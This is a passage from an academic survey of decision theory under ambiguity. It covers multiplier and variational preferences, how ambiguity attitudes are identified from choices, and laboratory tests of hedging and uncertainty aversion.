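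Most people are not risk neutral, so Strzalecki proposes measuring two certainty equivalents in dollars, x for the bet on the known urn and y for the bet on the unknown urn. We can infer the curvature of u from x, and then θ from y. In the earlier example, x = 25 and y = 16. If the person has no other wealth and her utility is a power function, x = 25 implies that u is the square root function, and y = 16 then implies that θ is about 12.2. If we had assumed linear utility, we would have mistaken her ordinary risk aversion for distrust of q.

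θ has the same unit as utility, so we can't conclude from θ = 12.2 that this person is more distrustful than someone with linear utility and θ = 100. We can compare people's θ directly only if they have the same u. Otherwise it is safer to compare how much they discount the same bet.

Once we know θ, the formula predicts the value of bets with other prizes. For a risk-neutral person with θ = 100, a bet with a prize of 10 should be worth 4.88. If she instead values it at 3.80, the same share of the prize as before, the smaller bet implies θ = 10, so no single θ fits both bets. Her choices would look more like maxmin expected utility.

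Economists who work with macroeconomic data usually choose θ instead by calculating how often someone with a given amount of data would fail to tell the tilted distribution from q, and picking a value for which such mistakes are reasonably common. Strzalecki considers the experimental method complementary, and suggests comparing estimates from individual choices with values calibrated to the whole economy. The two need not agree, because the experiments measure how cautious people are, while the calibration measures how much caution the data could justify.

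### Two subjective sources

The Anscombe–Aumann setting assumes that everyone accepts the odds on the wheel. Strzalecki proves a second version of the theorem without this assumption, in Ergin and Gul's setting, which replaces the wheel with a second source of subjective uncertainty. A state has two parts, s_a and s_b, and an act assigns a prize to each pair. For example, s_a could be tomorrow's temperature in the decision maker's home town and s_b the temperature in a foreign city she knows little about.

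Ergin and Gul's axioms, which resemble Savage's, produce subjective distributions q_a and q_b and the criterion

V(f) = Σ q_b(s_b) φ(Σ q_a(s_a) u(f(s_a, s_b))).

She first computes the act's expected utility for each foreign temperature, then applies φ to each result and takes the average. Under both distributions, it must be possible to divide any event into parts of any desired proportion, so each source needs infinitely many states and the sums are really integrals.

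The sure-thing principle applies here to all acts when E depends only on the foreign temperature. When E depends only on the home temperature, the principle applies only to acts that depend only on the home temperature. If it applied to all acts in this second case too, φ would have to be linear, just as applying the principle to the wheel would imply full independence.

Strzalecki adapts Schmeidler's axiom to express greater aversion to one source. Let f and g depend only on the foreign temperature, and let E be an event that depends only on the home temperature. If f ∼ g, then f_E g must be at least as good as f. Suppose f pays $100 if the foreign city is warm and g pays $100 if it is cold, where warm and cold are equally likely. Let E have probability ½. Then f_E g offers an even chance of $100 whatever the foreign temperature, with the home temperature replacing the wheel as the randomizing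 device. Under Ergin and Gul's axioms, and if every act is exactly as good as some sure prize, Strzalecki's condition holds if and only if φ is concave. Ergin and Gul defined the same attitude using probabilities taken from the representation, whereas Strzalecki's condition refers only to choices.

A similar change turns weak certainty independence into an axiom about events. For any event E that depends only on the home temperature, and any acts h and h′ that do so too,

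f_E h ≽ g_E h implies f_E h′ ≽ g_E h′ for all acts f and g.

The event takes the place of a fixed mixing weight, and h and h′ take the place of the constant acts, since neither depends on the foreign temperature. If E has probability ½, the proof of translation invariance works as before. So φ is again linear or negative exponential, and with a continuity axiom that makes q_b countably additive, we get

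V(f) = min over p of { Σ p(s_b) Σ q_a(s_a) u(f(s_a, s_b)) + θR(p, q_b) }.

The minimizing distribution tilts only the probabilities of the foreign temperature. With linear utility and θ = 100, an even chance of $100 is worth $50 to her if it depends on the home temperature and $37.99 if it depends on the foreign one, even though both probabilities are subjective.

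## What choices reveal about the cost function

The variational theorem guarantees that some cost function reproduces a person's choices, but an observer sees only the choices and in general has to recover the entire function from them. If she knows that the cost is θ times relative entropy from a given distribution, she only has to find θ, which Strzalecki infers from two certainty equivalents.

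### Comparing two people

Carla is more ambiguity averse than David if, for every act f and every constant act (sure thing) x, David finds f at least as good as x whenever Carla does. Maccheroni and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when the two have the same utility function u, once we fix its zero and unit, and Carla's cost is at most David's for every distribution.

The proof starts with constant acts. By definition, whenever Carla finds x at least as good as y, David does too. If he were indifferent when she strictly prefers x, we could take two lotteries w and z such that he strictly prefers w to z, then mix a little z into x and the same amount of w into y. Carla would still prefer the first mixture if the amount were small enough, but David would prefer the second, which contradicts the definition. So they rank all lotteries the same way and have the same u.

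Now let f have the profile a, and let x be Carla's certainty equivalent of f. She finds f as good as x, so David finds it at least as good, and his I(a) is at least as high as hers. The cost of p is the largest gap I(b) − E_p(b) over all profiles b. Every gap is at least as large for David, so the cost is too. Conversely, if Carla's costs are no higher than David's, then neither are her totals E_p(a) + c(p), nor the minimum of those totals. So whenever she values an act at u(x) or more, David does too.

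The more averse person has the larger set of distributions under maxmin expected utility and the lower θ under multiplier preferences. Two people with multiplier preferences can be ranked this way only if they have the same reference distribution. David's cost is zero at his reference distribution, so if Carla is more averse, her cost must be zero there too, and relative entropy is zero only at her own reference distribution. If David instead maximizes expected utility under q, Carla is more averse than he is exactly when her cost for q is zero. The benchmarks in Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition of ambiguity aversion are therefore the distributions with zero cost.

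Many pairs of people can't be ranked by ambiguity aversion. Someone with the quadratic cost 2(p−½)² values the profile (0.4, 0) at 0.18, and someone who uses maxmin expected utility with probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 values it at 0.16. They value (2, 0) at 0.5 and 0.8, respectively. The first person discounts small bets less and large bets more, so neither is more ambiguity averse than the other. The definition also doesn't rank people with different attitudes to known odds, even if one of them discounts every ambiguous bet more heavily.

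### Finding the slope of the cost

The mixtures a person chooses can reveal her cost function. Suppose we set a number s between 0 and 1, and she chooses a number α from 0 to 1. She wins with chance α(1−s) if a ball is red and (1−α)s if it is black, and winning has utility 1. If she maximized expected utility with a chance p of red, she would choose α = 1 when p is above s and α = 0 when p is below s. Someone averse to ambiguity may choose an α between 0 and 1.

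Her utility if the ball is red exceeds her utility if it is black by α(1−s) − (1−α)s = α − s. At the minimizing p, a small change in p must leave the total of expected utility and cost unchanged, so c′(p) = s − α. If her best α is strictly between 0 and 1, a small change in α must not affect the value either. Raising α changes expected utility at the rate p(1−s) − (1−p)s = p − s, so the minimizing p must equal s. Hence

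c′(s) = s − α.

Someone with the quadratic cost would choose as follows:

| s | Chosen α | Slope of c at s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.95 | −0.6 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.4 |
| 0.45 | 0.65 | −0.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The cost and its slope are both zero at 0.5. Between 0.35 and 0.5 the slope averages −0.3, so c(0.35) = 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, which agrees with 2(0.15)². *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) studies choices of mixtures under several kinds of preferences and finds that when the cost is smooth and strictly convex, the chosen mixture varies continuously with the terms of the bet.

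If s is below ⅓, this person chooses α = 1, and we learn only that the slope at s is s − 1 or steeper. To find out more we need a larger prize, though even that doesn't always help. Someone with maxmin expected utility who considers chances of red from 0.4 to 0.6 chooses α = 1 at s = 0.3 however large the prize, because a 30% chance of red has infinite cost.

### What limited stakes leave open

If utility is unbounded in even one direction, a person's choices determine c uniquely. Ball gives a short proof. Any cost function c defines a value

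J(b) = min over p of { E_p(b) + c(p) }

for every profile b, including profiles that no available act provides. Adding k to every utility raises J by k. If utility has no upper bound, a large enough k moves any profile into the available range, where her choices determine its value (and if it has no lower bound, we can subtract instead). So her choices determine J for all profiles. By a standard duality theorem, a convex, lower semicontinuous c is the largest gap J(b) − E_p(b), so only one such c fits.

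When utility is bounded, several cost functions usually represent the same choices. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that these include a smallest function c\* and a largest function d\*, and that every convex, lower semicontinuous function between the two also represents those choices.

The smallest cost function, c\*, is given by the formula in the variational theorem. For each p, c\*(p) is the largest value of I(b) − E_p(b) over the available profiles b. No other cost function can be lower, because E_p(b) + c(p) must be at least I(b) for each of those profiles.

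All cost functions agree at any distribution p that is tangent to I at some profile a strictly inside the range of utility. Each cost function c defines a concave value J that coincides with I near a, so the tangent at a never falls below J. The gap J(b) − E_p(b) is therefore largest at b = a, and c(p) must equal I(a) − E_p(a). The function d\* is the largest convex, lower semicontinuous function with these values at all such p. Since c\* and d\* produce the same minimum for every available act, so does any function between them.

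Suppose a decision maker has maxmin expected utility, with utilities from 0 to 1 and chances of red from 0.4 to 0.6. Then d\* is zero for chances in this range and infinite outside it, while c\* is the distance to the range. The c\* of a 30% chance is 0.1, because the bet (1, 0) is worth 0.4 to her but has an expected utility of 0.3 at that chance, and no other available profile has a larger gap. Nobody can tell from these choices whether she rules out a 30% chance or assigns it a cost of 0.1. Higher stakes would distinguish the two, because the profile (3, 0) is worth 1.2 with d\* and 0.4 with c\*.

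The earlier penalty |r − ½|, which made someone choose as if red and black were equally likely, is another c\*. It is the smallest cost function for expected utility at even odds when utilities run from 0 to 1. More generally, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that c\* never exceeds the length of the range of utility. If that range is finite, a person's choices can always be explained without assuming that she rules out any distribution.

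### Attitude and perceived ambiguity

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret c\* as measuring the decision maker's attitude to uncertainty and d\* as measuring the uncertainty she perceives. The first interpretation rests on the comparative theorem, which holds for c\* when utility is bounded.

The interpretation of d\* relies on unambiguous preference, the part of a person's ranking that mixing with a third act never reverses. It contains the comparisons that come out the same way under every distribution in a set C\*. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that C\* consists of the distributions where d\* is finite and their limit points. C\* is also the smallest closed convex set to which we can restrict the minimum in the variational formula without changing any value.

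With the quadratic cost and utilities between 0 and 1, the minimizing probability of the first state is always between ¼ and ¾, so C\* is that interval. A person with this cost values (1, 0) at 0.375 and prefers it to a sure 0.3, but not unambiguously. If we mix each option with (1, 0), putting a weight of 1/10 on the original option, (1, 0) stays the same and the sure 0.3 becomes (0.93, 0.03). She values that at 0.379, so she now prefers it to (1, 0). No mixture can reverse her preference for (1, 0) over a sure 0.2, because every probability of the first state in C\* is above 0.2.

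One person can be more averse to ambiguity than another and yet perceive less of it. Suppose someone has the same bounded utility as the quadratic person but uses maxmin expected utility with probabilities from 0.375 to 0.625. If two utilities differ by d, the maxmin person subtracts |d|/8 from their average and the quadratic person subtracts d²/8. Since |d| is at most 1, the maxmin person always subtracts at least as much, so she is more ambiguity averse, yet her C\* is smaller.

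Unbounded utility rules this out. Then c\* and d\* coincide, and a lower cost function is finite wherever a higher one is, so a more averse person always has at least as large a C\*. Under multiplier preferences, relative entropy is finite for every distribution over the two colors in an urn if q gives both a positive probability, so C\* contains every chance of red from 0 to 1. This holds for any finite θ. Even if θ is a million and a person values a $100 bet on the unknown urn at only about an eighth of a cent less than $50, she oddly seems to perceive as much ambiguity as possible and hardly mind it. C\* shrinks to q alone only at θ = ∞.

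Such a set may not describe anyone's beliefs. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi call the distributions in it "relevant", meaning only that they matter for behavior. A person may contemplate many distributions, but if she acts like an expected utility maximizer with one of them, that one is her only relevant prior. They do not try to distinguish the relevant priors from a true but unobservable set. We saw the difficulty earlier with someone who averaged the lowest and highest expected utilities but chose exactly like a maxmin person with a smaller set. *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019) calls this a long-standing identification problem and offers a new solution, with axioms that determine the mixing weight and the other parameters uniquely. Its family of preferences also extends variational and multiplier preferences beyond uncertainty aversion.

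### Choices a person can justify

Another response is to look at more than choices. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) introduced the two rankings that appeared earlier in Cerreia-Vioglio's account of where G comes from. The decision maker's objective ranking contains the comparisons she could persuade others to accept. Her subjective ranking is complete and guides her choices. It is rational if nobody can persuade her that it is mistaken.

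The objective ranking satisfies full independence, because anyone who accepts an argument that f is at least as good as g can extend it to mixtures of each with a third act. The ranking has to be complete only for constant acts. Gilboa and colleagues show that it then has the same form as unambiguous preference, which is Truman Bewley's unanimity rule for a closed convex set C of distributions.

Two axioms connect the rankings. Consistency requires that if an act f is objectively at least as good as an act g, she finds f at least as good as g. Caution requires that if f is not objectively at least as good as a constant act x, she finds x at least as good as f.

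Together these axioms lead to maxmin expected utility. Let m be the lowest expected utility of f over C. If a constant act has utility m or less, f is objectively at least as good, so by Consistency the decision maker also finds f at least as good. If the constant act has utility above m, some distribution in C gives f a lower expected utility, so by Caution she finds the constant act at least as good as f. By continuity, she is indifferent between f and a constant act with utility m. This argument does not assume uncertainty aversion. Gilboa and colleagues assume certainty independence for the subjective ranking, but Cerreia-Vioglio shows that risk independence is enough. If Caution also breaks ties in favor of the constant act, Gilboa and colleagues need only assume that the subjective ranking is complete, transitive and continuous.

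Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as essential and Caution as much more demanding. If the evidence allows any number of red balls in an urn, including none, then under Caution a bet on red is worth no more than losing the bet for sure. Without Caution, a person with maxmin preferences might use only part of C, or even a single distribution from it.

Cerreia-Vioglio's weak caution lets her ask for less certainty. For variational preferences it has a simple interpretation: the cost function has a finite maximum k on C. If f is not objectively at least as good as x, then some p in C gives it an expected utility below u(x), and

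V(f) ≤ E_p(u(f)) + c(p) < u(x) + k.

She may therefore choose f over x, but never over a constant act that is better than x by k. With the quadratic cost and C containing all probabilities, k is ½, so she values an act at no more than ½ above its worst outcome. With multiplier preferences and two equally likely states, k is θ ln 2, the limit we found earlier on the value of a bet. If q spreads its probability over infinitely many states, relative entropy has no maximum, and multiplier preferences violate weak caution. Adding certainty independence strengthens weak caution to Caution, and the result is again maxmin expected utility.

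Two people can now share the same C but have different cost functions, so information and taste play separate roles. But an observer must find out which comparisons each person could justify, and choices among acts do not reveal this. Gilboa and colleagues treat which arguments convince people as an empirical question. Cerreia-Vioglio adds that a person may complete her objective ranking using fewer distributions than C contains, and that the axioms only identify the case in which she uses them all.

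### Definite probabilities without expected utility

As we saw with Epstein's benchmarks, an observer can mistake a dislike of known chances for a dislike of ambiguity. A probabilistically sophisticated person judges an act only by the probabilities that some distribution q gives to its consequences, but she may still violate expected utility. Multiplier preferences are probabilistically sophisticated when every event can be divided into parts with any desired shares of its probability under q.

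Strzalecki (2011), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences*, shows that a weak independence condition excludes such cases. Suppose utility is unbounded, all distributions with finite cost are countably additive, and q can divide events as just described. Suppose also that a probabilistically sophisticated person with variational preferences satisfies independence for bets on a single event A, and that she cares what she gets both if A occurs and if it doesn't. Then she maximizes expected utility for all acts. For example, independence for bets on whether a die shows a six would be enough, provided that the die is part of the state.

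In the proof, independence makes her an expected utility maximizer for bets on A, with some probability r for A. Because utility is unbounded and the cost function is unique, any distribution that gives A a different probability must have infinite cost.

Second, let E be any event that is as likely as A under q. Take a distribution p with finite cost and swap its probabilities on the part of A outside E and the part of E outside A. These parts are equally likely under q, and a probabilistically sophisticated person does not care which of them yields a given consequence. The swap therefore leaves the cost unchanged and finite, so A must also have probability r under the new distribution. This probability equals p(E), so p(E) = r.

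Third, if two smaller disjoint events are equally likely under q, we can add the same event to each to make both as likely as A. Then p must also give the two smaller events equal probabilities. If we divide the states into n events that are equally likely under q, p gives each the probability 1/n. Since n can be as large as we like, p = q. Only q has finite cost, so the preference is expected utility.

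Massimo Marinacci had already proved such a result for maxmin expected utility, assuming that all the distributions agree on some event. Strzalecki shows that this assumption amounts to independence for bets on that event. For variational preferences, it is enough that the distributions at each cost level agree on some event, which may differ between levels.

Multiplier preferences are an exception because independence fails for bets on every such event. This explains the two remedies we found for the three-color problem. The modeler can either leave the known risk out of the states or drop the assumption that q alone describes how the person compares events.

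### Fear that every model is wrong

The axioms in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, also connect two rankings. The decision maker has a set Q of models, but she fears that none of them is exactly right. For each model q, a cost c(p, q) measures how reluctant she is to consider p as a departure from q, and

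I_q(a) = min over p of { E_p(a) + c(p, q) }

is the value of the profile a if she starts from that model. One act dominates another if its value is at least as high for every q in Q. This ranking is usually incomplete. When she has to choose, she uses the lowest of these values. The reasoning is the same as for Caution, because f dominates a constant act only if that act's utility is no higher than the lowest I_q. Taking the minimum over q first gives the variational formula we met earlier, in which the cost of p depends on the nearest model.

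Suppose a decision maker has two models of an urn, with chances of red of 0.4 and 0.6, linear utility in dollars and a cost of 100 times relative entropy. If she were sure that one of the models was right, but not which, she would value a $100 bet on red at $40. Her fear that both are misspecified lowers this to $29.15. Someone with a single even-odds model and a cost of 52.6 times relative entropy would also value the bet at $29.15, so we can't tell from this bet whether she is unsure which model to use or distrusts them all. A $10 bet distinguishes the two cases, because it is worth $3.88 to the person with two models and $4.76 to the person with one. The values differ because the fear of misspecification has almost no effect at low stakes, while doubt about which model to use still lowers the bet's value.

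Andrews and colleagues apply these axioms to the earlier example of a researcher choosing an estimator. For each possible value of the parameter, she ranks estimators as if she knew that value but still feared that her model gave the wrong distribution for the data. Certainty independence and the sure-thing principle narrow down her cost function as before. Suppose she first tests whether about half the participants received the treatment. Under the sure-thing principle, her ranking of two estimators when the data pass must not depend on what she would do if they failed. A further axiom makes θ the same for all parameter values. It requires that whenever the model gives two estimators' losses the same distribution, she ranks both estimators the same way against any constant loss.

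Andrews and colleagues also introduce constrained multiplier preferences, which combine the two approaches by ruling out some distributions and assigning the rest an entropy cost. In one example, two teams run an experiment, and the researcher trusts only one of them to follow the protocol. The person who took the ⅓ chance of red as given in the three-color problem had preferences of this kind.

The axiom behind this combination concerns ways to split an act's payoff. Translated from losses to utilities, it requires her to prefer the profile a strictly to a sure k exactly when she can write a = b + d and k = m + n such that constraint preferences strictly favor b over m and multiplier preferences strictly favor d over n. To see why the costs add up, let I₁ and I₂ be the two functionals, with costs c₁ and c₂. For every split and every p,

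I₁(b) + I₂(d) ≤ E_p(b) + c₁(p) + E_p(d) + c₂(p) = E_p(a) + c₁(p) + c₂(p).

So no split can be worth more than the variational value of a with the cost c₁ + c₂, and by duality, splits can come arbitrarily close to that value. In the three-color problem, for example, she can assign the whole payoff of the bet on red to the constraint preferences, which value it at its known odds.

### What finite data can refute

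Real data contain finitely many choices. Suppose we know u and have measured the values v₁, …, vₙ of the profiles a₁, …, aₙ, one of which is a sure 0. Some variational preference fits these data exactly when, for each profile aᵢ, there is a distribution pᵢ with

vⱼ ≤ vᵢ + E_pᵢ(aⱼ − aᵢ) for every j.

If a variational formula fits the measured values, the distribution that attains the minimum at each aᵢ satisfies these inequalities. Conversely, given distributions pᵢ that satisfy them, we can assign each pᵢ the cost vᵢ − E_pᵢ(aᵢ) and every other distribution an infinite cost. The inequalities ensure that no cost is negative and that the formula returns the measured values.

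For example, no variational preference assigns 0.2 to (1, 0) and 0.5 to (2, 0). The tangent at (1, 0) would have to give the first state a probability of at least 0.3 to be consistent with the value of (2, 0), but at most 0.2 to be consistent with the value of a sure 0. Data that pass the test still leave much of the cost function undetermined. Measuring the value vᵢ of an act aᵢ shows only that the cost of every distribution p is at least vᵢ − E_p(aᵢ), with equality for at least one p.

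Often we observe only which of two acts a person chose. Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, study axioms under which a ranking must survive certain transformations of both options. If u is known, weak certainty independence lets us add the same constant to both utility profiles without changing their ranking. The order in which we add several constants makes no difference. For transformations with this property, Caradonna and Chambers prove that a complete and transitive ranking that fits the observed choices and satisfies the axiom exists exactly when applying every transformation to every observed comparison produces no cycle with a strict preference.

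Someone with the logarithmic smooth model from earlier values (1, 0) at 0.40 and (2, 1) at 1.47, so she chooses a sure 0.42 over (1, 0), and (2, 1) over a sure 1.45. The two choices have no option in common, so transitivity alone cannot show that they are inconsistent. But under weak certainty independence, adding 1 to both options in the first choice preserves her preference, so she must also prefer a sure 1.42 to (2, 1). Since she prefers (2, 1) to a sure 1.45, transitivity then implies that she prefers 1.42 to 1.45, which contradicts the assumption that more utility is better. Two choices are therefore enough to refute weak certainty independence.

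Certainty independence is harder to test, because it involves mixtures with different constants, and their order matters. Mixing an act half and half with x and then with y leaves more y than x. Some restrictions then concern acts that nobody has compared. Suppose we observe

½f + ½x ≻ ½g + ½y and ½f + ½y ≻ ½g + ½x

for two constant acts x and y. If she found g at least as good as f, certainty independence would give

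½g + ½x ≽ ½f + ½x ≻ ½g + ½y ≽ ½f + ½y ≻ ½g + ½x,

which is a cycle. So she must prefer f to g, even though we never offered her that choice.

Caradonna and Chambers give an example with sequences of fruit in which two pairs of observations lead to opposite predictions of this kind. No ranking can fit these observations and satisfy the axiom, yet applying the transformations to the data produces no cycle. Their general test therefore tracks sets of comparisons that cannot all hold and combines them to find further restrictions, a method adapted from automated theorem proving. The test covers every version of independence in the variational literature, but not uncertainty aversion, which compares a mixture with the acts that go into it.

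## Do people prefer to hedge? Tests of uncertainty aversion

Testing uncertainty aversion requires offering people mixtures. In a laboratory, experimenters usually do this by tossing a coin, and how much the toss helps people hedge may depend on when the coin lands.

### Before or after the draw

If the chance of red is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, our maxmin person values a bet on either color at 0.4, and an even mixture of the two, decided by a coin tossed after the draw, at 0.5. Now suppose the coin is tossed before the draw and decides which color she bets on. Heads gives her a bet on red and tails a bet on black, each worth 0.4 to her. If she values the toss by averaging the values of these two bets, it is worth only 0.4 to her, and she has no reason to want it.

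Reversal of order is the condition that equates the two. Write α∘f ⊕ (1−α)∘g for a lottery over acts, in which the wheel stops before the state becomes known and gives her f with chance α and g otherwise. The condition requires that

α∘f ⊕ (1−α)∘g ∼ αf + (1−α)g.

Anscombe and Aumann assumed this condition, but Fishburn's version of the setting contains only the right-hand side, so the variational theorem does not need it. An experimenter who tosses the coin first, however, needs the condition to interpret the results as a test of the theorem's axioms.

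Howard Raiffa used the same idea in 1961 to argue against Ellsberg that nobody has to accept ambiguity. If you toss a fair coin to pick your color, your chance of winning is ½ whatever the urn contains. The usual answer is that once the coin has landed, you again have a bet on one color with unknown odds.

Several theories give up reversal of order. Kyoungwon Seo's 2009 model drops it but keeps monotonicity. In Kota Saito's 2015 model, a parameter δ measures how far a person believes that randomizing removes the ambiguity, so a coin tossed before the draw would be worth 0.5δ + 0.4(1−δ) to the person above. In Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang's 2020 model, the coin is a complete hedge if Nature fixes the chance of red before the coin lands, but no hedge if Nature can still choose that chance after the coin has determined her bet.

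Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, turn the standard order around. Their main example is a bet that pays $10 if the coin and the ball "match":

| | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $10 | $0 |
| Tails | $0 | $10 |

If we read the table by columns, the matching bet has an even chance of paying $10 whichever color is drawn, so it is as good as a bet on the coin. If we read it by rows, the matching bet is a bet on one color at unknown odds whichever way the coin lands, so it is only as good as a bet on red. With linear utility and a capacity of 0.4 for each color, the matching bet is worth $5 by columns and $4 by rows. Nobody can follow both readings and still make Ellsberg's choices, because the matching bet would have to be as good as both the coin bet and the color bet, and Ellsberg's choices rank the coin bet higher.

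The standard setting assumes the column reading. Monet and Vergopoulos axiomatize the row reading, in which a person computes a Choquet value for each outcome of the coin and then averages these values. She is indifferent to having the coin determine which of two equally good color bets she gets. She is still averse to ambiguity, because she dislikes having the ball determine which of two equally good coin bets she gets, which would make known odds unknown. Monet and Vergopoulos think both orders are plausible and that the choice between them should depend on the application.

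### What ambiguity-averse people do with a coin

Dominiak and Schnedler (2009), in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, asked whether people who avoid the unknown urn also like mixtures. Ninety subjects in Mannheim, most of them students, valued tickets that each paid 100 "Taler" if the ticket's color matched the ball drawn. One urn held ten white and ten yellow balls, and the other held 20 white and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Another ticket became a yellow ticket for the unknown urn if a coin landed heads and a white one if it landed tails. For each ticket, subjects made 20 choices between the ticket and a sure payment ranging from 2.5 to 97.5 Taler. The experimenters paid every choice.

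Two subjects made intransitive choices. Of the other 88, 48 were averse to the unknown urn. The next table divides them by how they valued the coin ticket. The people in the first row valued white and yellow equally, so for them the comparison corresponds most closely to Schmeidler's axiom.

| Ambiguity-averse subjects | Coin ticket worth more than both color tickets | Equal to one or in between | Worth less than both |
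|---|---|---|---|
| No color preference (35) | 6 | 17 | 12 |
| No color preference, and consider the coin fair (29) | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| All (48) | 10 | 24 | 14 |

Only 6 of 35 subjects (17%) put a higher value on the mixture. Dominiak and Schnedler found no significant relationship between attitudes toward uncertainty and attitudes toward randomization. If anything, uncertainty-averse subjects tended to dislike the coin flip, which is the opposite of what the uncertainty aversion axiom predicts.

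Only the 12 subjects in the last column violate uncertainty aversion, because the axiom permits indifference. The results are a bigger problem for the theory around the axiom. In the Anscombe–Aumann setting, the coin ticket is the same lottery as a bet on the known urn, which all 35 subjects preferred to a bet on the unknown urn, so almost all of them should have been in the first column. Treating the coin as part of the state fits the results better. Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey showed in 1996 that a person with a convex capacity is then indifferent to a fair coin, and 16 of the 29 subjects in the second row behaved that way.

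A defender of the axiom can reply that the coin was tossed before the draw, since it determined which ticket a subject received. The axiom covers such a toss only if we also assume reversal of order. The defender can also point out that the stakes were tiny. A hundred Taler were worth 10 euro cents, and the method measured values in steps of half a cent, so it may have missed slight preferences among some people in the middle column.

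Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2016), in *Hedging and Ambiguity*, addressed the first of these points by varying the order of events. A bag held 24 marbles, blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each subject named one color for a coin landing heads and one for tails, and won €5 if the marble drawn matched the color named for the side that came up. Naming the same color twice is an ordinary bet on the unknown bag. Naming different colors gives an even chance of winning whatever the bag contains. In two treatments the subjects decided first, and the marble was then drawn before the coin toss in one and after it in the other. In a third treatment, someone tossed the coin under a cup before the subjects decided.

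When the draw came before the coin, as the axiom assumes, about a third of the 60 subjects hedged, compared with the half expected from random choice. Whether the draw or the coin came first made no significant difference. The form listed blue first both times, so a person who just ticked the first box would not have hedged. Oechssler and colleagues therefore ran a control with 57 new subjects in which ticking the first box twice was a hedge. The share who hedged rose to 44%, but the change was not significant.

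Oechssler and colleagues cautiously conclude from a null result that reversal of order seems to hold. With about 60 people per group and a third of them hedging, the shares who hedge in two groups would have to differ by roughly 17 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Monet and Vergopoulos interpret the same data differently, suggesting that the majority may be reading the table by rows whatever order the experimenter announces.

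Each subject made only one decision, so we can't tell which of them were averse to ambiguity. A subject who was neutral to ambiguity and had no favorite color could have ticked any boxes. But if 55% were averse, as in Mannheim, and all of them strictly preferred to hedge, at least 55% of subjects would have hedged. Fewer did, so some averse subjects evidently did not strictly prefer to hedge.

People can also hedge with money, by buying some income in every state. *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a 2019 experiment by Federico Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Kota Saito that shares its title with Xia's paper, gave subjects these choices at varying prices. Most subjects maximized some utility function, and most responded to prices in the direction expected utility predicts, but too weakly to be fully consistent with it. Sydney Afriat proved that if any increasing utility function explains a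 finite set of purchases from ordinary budgets, a concave one does too, so this kind of evidence cannot settle whether people like to hedge.

### When the payment method is itself a hedge

Most experiments on ambiguity ask each person several questions and pay for one of them, chosen at random, so that she will treat each question as if it were the only one. But someone who values mixtures may instead consider the questions together and use her answers to hedge across them.

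Suppose bets on a known urn pay $100 and bets on an unknown urn pay $105. Our maxmin person, with linear utility, values the known bets at $50 and the unknown ones at 0.4 × $105 = $42. If she is asked only one question, she takes the known urn. But suppose the experimenter asks her to choose an urn for a bet on red and another for a bet on black, and will toss a coin after a single draw to decide which choice counts. If she chooses the unknown urn both times, she has an even chance of $105 whatever color is drawn. This is worth $52.50, more than the $50 from choosing the known urn twice, so she chooses the unknown urn both times and the experimenter records her as neutral toward ambiguity.

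*Randomize at your own Risk* tests whether people hedge across choices when payment is random. Subjects chose between betting on a bag with one red and one blue chip and betting on a bag with two chips of unknown colors, which paid slightly more. A control group made only one choice, which gave a baseline for strict ambiguity aversion, while the other groups were paid for a randomly selected choice. The comparison suggests that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their choices as one combined problem, while the rest treated each choice separately.

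No solution to this difficulty is perfect. Paying subjects for every choice, as in Mannheim, also lets them hedge, since a composition that is bad for yellow tickets is good for white ones. Dominiak and Schnedler used separate draws and did not tell subjects which tickets were coming. Asking each subject only one question removes the hedge, but it also prevents the experimenter from comparing a person's attitude to ambiguity with her attitude to mixtures.

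Another proposal is to toss the coin before people decide and keep the result hidden. Monet and Vergopoulos explain why this could work for someone who reads the table by rows. Whichever question the coin has selected, she does best if she gave her preferred answer to it, so she has no reason to answer strategically. But Oechssler and colleagues also used this order in their third treatment, and the share who hedged was only slightly lower.

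Supporters of uncertainty aversion can't use the incentive problem to explain away every unfavorable result, because the problem arises only if people value the hedge. Experiments with random payment have underestimated ambiguity aversion if most people value it. If few do, those experiments are reasonably safe from the problem, but then few people have the preference that the axiom was meant to capture.

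### Machina's reflection example

The next challenge to uncertainty aversion uses bets with more than two prizes. Ellsberg's bets have only two, and Dillenberger and Segal (2015) recount Mark Machina's claim that some aspects of ambiguity aversion appear only with three or more. In Machina's 2009 reflection example, an urn holds 100 balls. Fifty are marked 1 or 2 and fifty are marked 3 or 4, but the proportions within each group are unknown.

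| Act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| B | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| C | $0 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| D | $0 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

Reversing the order of the numbers in A gives D, and reversing B gives C. Our information about the urn is the same in either direction, so a person should find A as good as D and B as good as C. If she prefers B to A, she should also prefer C to D.

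Choquet expected utility does not allow this. Let the three prizes have utilities 0, ½ and 1. Then

A is worth ½v({1, 2, 3}) + ½v({2}), and B is worth ½v({1, 2, 3}) + ½v({3}),

C is worth ½v({2, 3, 4}) + ½v({2}), and D is worth ½v({2, 3, 4}) + ½v({3}).

She prefers A to B exactly when v({2}) is above v({3}), and the same condition determines whether she prefers C to D. Given the symmetry, she must therefore be indifferent between A and B, and between C and D. The two rankings match because of tail-separability, a consequence of comonotonic independence. If two acts share their worst outcome in some state, changing it in both doesn't affect their ranking, as long as it is still the worst. Raising the prize for ball 4 to $4,000 and then lowering the prize for ball 1 to $0 turns A and B into C and D.

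L'Haridon and Placido (2010), in *Betting on Machina's reflection example*, offered people bets of this form, and over 70% of them violated tail-separability.

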